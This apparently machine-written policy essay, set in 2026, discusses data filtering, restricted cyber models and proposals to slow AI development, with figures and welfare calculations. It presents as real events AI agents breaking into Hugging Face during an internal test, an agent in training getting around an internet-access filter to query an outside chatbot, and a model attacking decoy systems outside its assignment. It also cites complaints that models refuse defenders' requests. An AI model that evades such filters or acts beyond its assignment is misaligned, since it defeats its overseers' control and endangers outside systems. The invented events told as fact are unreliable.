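A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, as Evo's developers did with human viruses, instead of teaching it to withhold that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training general language models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The models' scores on tests of dangerous biology fell much closer to guessing, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

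It was also hard to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models, even by training them on as many as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. In a model that anyone can download, refusals are usually much easier to remove than filtered knowledge is to restore. Filtering is therefore one of the few measures that would still protect people if someone stole the model's weights.

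Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. This removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on general tests. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to confine what a small model learned about a sensitive subject to one part of its network, which they could then delete. If this works in large models, a developer might train one model and delete that part only from the public version.

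These experiments used models far less capable than Astra, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An agent with internet access could look up much of what its developer had left out of the training data.

Filtering seems much less promising for hacking. Few people need the recipe for a particular toxin, so a developer can leave it out without making the model much less useful. But hacking relies on the same understanding of programs that makes Astra good at software engineering.

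### Where separation inside one model stops

Tiered access does not protect against someone who has stolen the weights. OpenAI now encrypts stored copies of Astra and restricts who can access them, which makes theft harder.

An attacker can also avoid the controls by waiting for another company to release a similar model. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and AISI put the gap at four to eight months. If those figures hold for hacking, a model as capable as Astra could become available for anyone to download between December 2026 and May 2027. The lag might be longer for hacking than for the general tests behind the estimates, but even a year would give a hospital that runs old software little time to prepare.

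Restrictions on customers also do not cover the developer's own use, which begins before release and often has fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face agents were running in an internal test. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of Astra that involves tools, alerts staff who can stop the work, and tests a new model's behaviour before employees may use it. The pauses that followed the incidents suggest that earlier controls were too weak.

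A developer can make a model that acts on its own less dangerous by training it to stay within its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* presents this as one of the model's main improvements. In a test with decoy systems outside the assignment, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a decoy 0.07 percent of the time, compared with 5.51 percent for the previous cyber model and 49.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell to zero when the instructions included safety rules. Greenblatt's doubt applies here too, because OpenAI included a simulation of the Hugging Face attack in the training.

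Such obedience may increase the danger of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many methods for making AI do what people want also make it more useful to people who want to cause harm. GPT-6 Cyber completes almost anything an approved user asks and rarely strays from the task, so it would be a very reliable weapon for a criminal who took over that user's account. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the conflict is unavoidable, and they recommend combining obedience with measures such as resistance to tricks and good governance. OpenAI's identity checks and security keys are a start, but they have to work for every approved account.

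### Whether defence can be separated from attack

To protect a system, a defender has to find a flaw, show that an attacker could use it, write a repair and get people to install it. An attacker needs only the first two steps. The overlap between defense and attack is worst at the second step, because security teams usually have more flaws than they can repair at once and need to know which ones are dangerous.

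Daybreak Blue separates the two uses fairly well by its own measure. With it, Astra completed every request to find, analyse or patch a flaw and 92 percent of requests to prove that one was real, but only 3.5 percent of the advanced attacks. It generally allows users to prove that a single flaw is dangerous, but not to build a full attack.

Not all defenders accept that line. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models have refused many defenders' requests at high rates. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This complaint will become stronger as open-weight models improve, because restrictions will then hinder honest users more than criminals.

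A developer can avoid the problem by doing the defensive work itself and handing over only the results, as OpenAI did with its mathematics. The company used GPT-6 Cyber to find at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, so Firefox's users get a safer browser without being given a model that can attack it. OpenAI also used the model to prepare repairs for 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per possible flaw.

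But publishing a repair also reveals the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, giving it the repair and a short description of each. Astra got full marks even at its lowest effort level. It may have remembered some of these flaws from its training, but it also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws that became public after its training data ended. A criminal with a similar model could therefore turn each new repair into an attack on everyone who had not yet installed it.

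Browsers update themselves within days, but hospitals and power companies take longer to update their systems, and some of their older equipment no longer receives updates. After Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre advised taking such equipment offline.

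## Proposals to build general AI more slowly

People who propose a slowdown still want the benefits of general AI, but want safety work to catch up before the most dangerous models exist. Hospitals that take months to repair their software would be safer if new AI models arrived more slowly, and developers would have more time to learn why their agents break out of tests.

### Amodei's three steps

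After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall. Amodei, who heads one of those companies, made the same demand that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

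Amodei did not propose to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as how the finished models behave.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some agreements of this kind might break competition law, so governments would have to help.
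3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with a reliable way to check that each side complies.

24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави* reports that Amodei's options for the third step range from a ban on clearly dangerous uses, through joint testing and a limit on self-improvement, to a general slowdown or halt. He thinks a general halt is unlikely soon, because it would be hard to verify and some country might cheat.

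Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying their dangers then, he writes, was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now observe dangerous behaviour directly.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to admit evaluators. But according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Trump later brought the companies to the White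 House, where they agreed to the first of Amodei's three steps, admitting outside evaluators, but not to the other two.

Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence altogether.

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two interruptions that followed the Hugging Face attack. In September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The company then paused much more of its training, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November.

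| Company and month | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
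| Anthropic, November | Using a new model to help build a stronger one | 14 days per model, as an experiment |

By November OpenAI was releasing new models again. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another, while smaller research projects continued.

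Anthropic's delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to move more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work. It has also built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Six weeks is a short delay, but Anthropic now makes more progress in that time than it used to. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress would have taken about twelve weeks in 2025. The delay does not seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although other news may have contributed.

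Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a five-part law that includes a speed limit on self-improvement. He suggests initially requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, even if its AI could design each one overnight. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. Neither wait would limit how much each generation could improve on the last.

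Outsiders can only partly check any of this. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as employees since mid-October. But thezvi, a critic who welcomed the original commitment, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are withholding some access, partly to protect trade secrets.

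### Moving computing power from self-improvement to medicine

In November 2026 Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposed in Townhall that AI companies "stop racing toward recursive self-improvement and start curing disease". He cites an estimate that developers use less than 40 percent of their computing power to run models for users. He wants each developer to commit at least 75 percent to that use, and he wants the evaluators already inside the companies to check that it does. He also wants the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, to aim at curing cancer before Trump's term ends.

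Capping the share of computing that companies use for development would separate AI's benefits from its dangers according to what the computing is for. Companies would keep the same models but use more of their computing to serve patients and customers and less to build successors. The cap would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals could still be customers. It could slow the growth of dangerous abilities, at least at first. If companies now use 60 percent of their computing for development, the rule would cut that to 25 percent. But once a company's total computing had grown to 2.4 times its current level, that 25 percent would equal the amount it uses for development now. A lasting limit would have to cap the amount of computing used for development rather than the share.

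Thayer calls the cancer goal "very doable" because he thinks computation may now be the bottleneck in biomedical discovery, but the evidence on drug development suggests it isn't. Even rentosertib, which is already in its final trial, may not win approval before Trump's term ends in January 2029. More computing could produce many more drug candidates in two years, but testing whether they keep patients alive for five years would still take at least five years.

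### Bostrom's case for speed

If a slowdown delays cures, people will die who could have been saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. A year's delay would therefore lead to about 62 million additional deaths if superintelligence could prevent every death, and proportionally fewer if it could prevent only some.

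Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, he supposes, could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent.

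He then asks how long to wait if safety research is reducing the risk. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in the coming year, so waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 2.5 percent of its current value. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After nine years the risk is about 19 percent, and another year would reduce it too little to justify delaying the launch. If research removed only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, waiting would not be worthwhile even in the first year. This example is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's simplest model of timing.

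In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is less than ten years. When he allows the speed of safety research to vary, he usually recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. He argues that researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system.

Amodei also thinks researchers need capable models to study, but he wants to slow down before the most dangerous ones exist. The events of 2026 favour slowing down at that earlier point. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, whereas Bostrom's model assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch and that a finished system awaiting deployment endangers nobody.

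Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position "accelerationism" and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should want superintelligence sooner because they are more likely to die while waiting for it, but Haggstrom, who is 58, worries more that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Another critic objected in an online discussion of the paper that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint as complete, but that it might be part of a better view and was worth working out separately. He explains in a foreword that he had planned a second analysis, of how to minimise the risk of extinction. That analysis could give very different dates, since extinction would also prevent the lives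 of everyone who might be born later.

The 1,400 years also depend on the bundling claim, and Bostrom acknowledges that a medical breakthrough from specialised AI could push the best launch date back considerably. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, they might wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they would face today in waiting ten. He doubts such a breakthrough will come soon, since new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

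### What a ten-year wait would cost

The following calculation uses Jones's welfare formula and his values, with γ at 2, but is not in his paper. If general AI would halve mortality and bring 10 percent growth, and launching it today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, then launching now gives an expected welfare of 0.8 × 458.0, or 366.4.

If society instead waits ten years without AI, people first get ten years of ordinary life, which are worth 55.2. A successful launch would then be worth 376.2 as seen from today, after allowing for discounting and for the people who die during the wait. Waiting is better if

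55.2 + (1 − δ) × 376.2 > 366.4

so the risk δ must have fallen below 17.3 percent. The required fall is smaller if narrow AI, with no risk of its own, lowers the death rate in the meantime:

| Narrow AI during the wait | Annual death rate during the wait | Waiting pays if the later risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 17.3% |
| A fifth of general AI's medical benefit | 0.9% | 18.2% |
| Half of it | 0.75% | 19.5% |
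| All of it | 0.5% | 21.7% |

In the last row, waiting is better even if safety research achieves nothing, because people get ten more years with the better medicine before they face the risk of launching general AI, and they give up only faster growth. Even after the ten years, they would want to launch only if the risk had fallen to about 3.5 percent. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on the medical gains being available only from general AI.

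A long wait makes less sense if AI is already fairly safe. If the risk today is below 5.8 percent, ten years without any AI would do more harm than good, even if the wait removed the risk completely. For a two-year wait, the upper end of what Amodei asks for, that threshold is 1.3 percent. If the risk today is 20 percent, a two-year wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to 19.5 percent.

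Houlden extended Jones's simpler model to test a six-month pause, with 30 percent growth under AI. The pause cut a 1 percent annual extinction risk by a twentieth or a tenth. It lowered welfare by around 0.4 percent in most cases and raised it by up to 3.3 percent in the others. The pause helped only when people still valued extra wealth highly and either they cared a great deal about the future or the pause cut the risk by a tenth.

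These calculations probably overestimate the harm of a real slowdown, since people would keep the AI they already have. Doctors could keep using today's general models as well as narrow ones, and would only have to wait longer for improvements.

### Protective technologies first

Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. Suppose a model that could help someone design a pandemic virus is three years away and universal DNA screening is five years away. The world would be exposed for two years. If developers delayed the model by one year and governments finished the screening one year sooner, society would get both in four years, without the period of exposure.

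Building defences first works best when they do not depend on the dangerous technology. Screening DNA orders and replacing old hospital computers, for example, do not require a stronger general model. The approach works less well in computer security, where developers cannot build the defence without also building the means of attack, though they can give defenders a head start.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should slow down a company that may know more than the regulator does and care less about harm to others. Society learns about a new technology by using more of it and by letting time pass, since some side effects appear only after years. In the paper's model, nobody can reverse an increase in scale, so learning through greater use is risky. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits.

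They propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period, based on what it has learned so far. The company may choose any scale up to that maximum without penalty, but may not exceed it. The limit rises if tests go well and stays where it is if they reveal a problem.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, this policy guarantees the best worst-case result, whatever else the company knows and however it weighs harm to others. A company that learns of a hidden danger can hold back, which helps everyone, while the limit restrains a company that ignores the danger. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep. Under other policies, a company might change its behaviour to get easier rules later.

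Koh and Sanguanmoo also model protective work by letting a harmful technology become safe over time, at a rate that may fall as the technology's scale grows. Slowing down then gives safety researchers more time while the problem is still small enough to fix.

Applying this to AI would be harder. The model has one company and a regulator that can measure the technology's scale, whereas AI developers have rivals and nobody can reliably measure how dangerous an AI system is. Amodei's waiting period does not need such a measure, but it does not adjust to the test results.

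### Rivals, spare computing power and wasted time

Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week delay fits within those leads, but to gain the extra year or two Amodei wants, the United States would need an agreement with China or a way to hold China back.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from stealing or copying American models. These measures could lengthen America's lead, but they also give China a reason to see the whole plan as an attempt to keep it behind, which makes an agreement less likely.

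The critic thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would get far ahead of the most advanced American models if the Americans paused. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, they would also slow down once there was less to copy, though nobody has tested this. Slowing American companies alone would be simpler, and AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require it with little preparation.

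A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. If companies stopped training but kept buying chips, and their computing power doubled every year, they could resume training after two years with four times as much. The next model might then be far more capable than any that researchers had studied. Amodei's plan reduces this danger by letting training continue. After a full pause, a government could limit the computing power used to train each new model, so that capabilities rose in several small steps instead of one large one.

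Finally, a delay helps only if people use the time well. The biologists of 1974 used their moratorium to work out how to contain the experiments. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if its safety work has not made enough progress by January, but the company itself will decide what counts as enough.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would make misuse harder, but the slowdown could still fail because the agents most likely to escape would keep running inside the companies that built them. Patients would also wait longer for any benefit.
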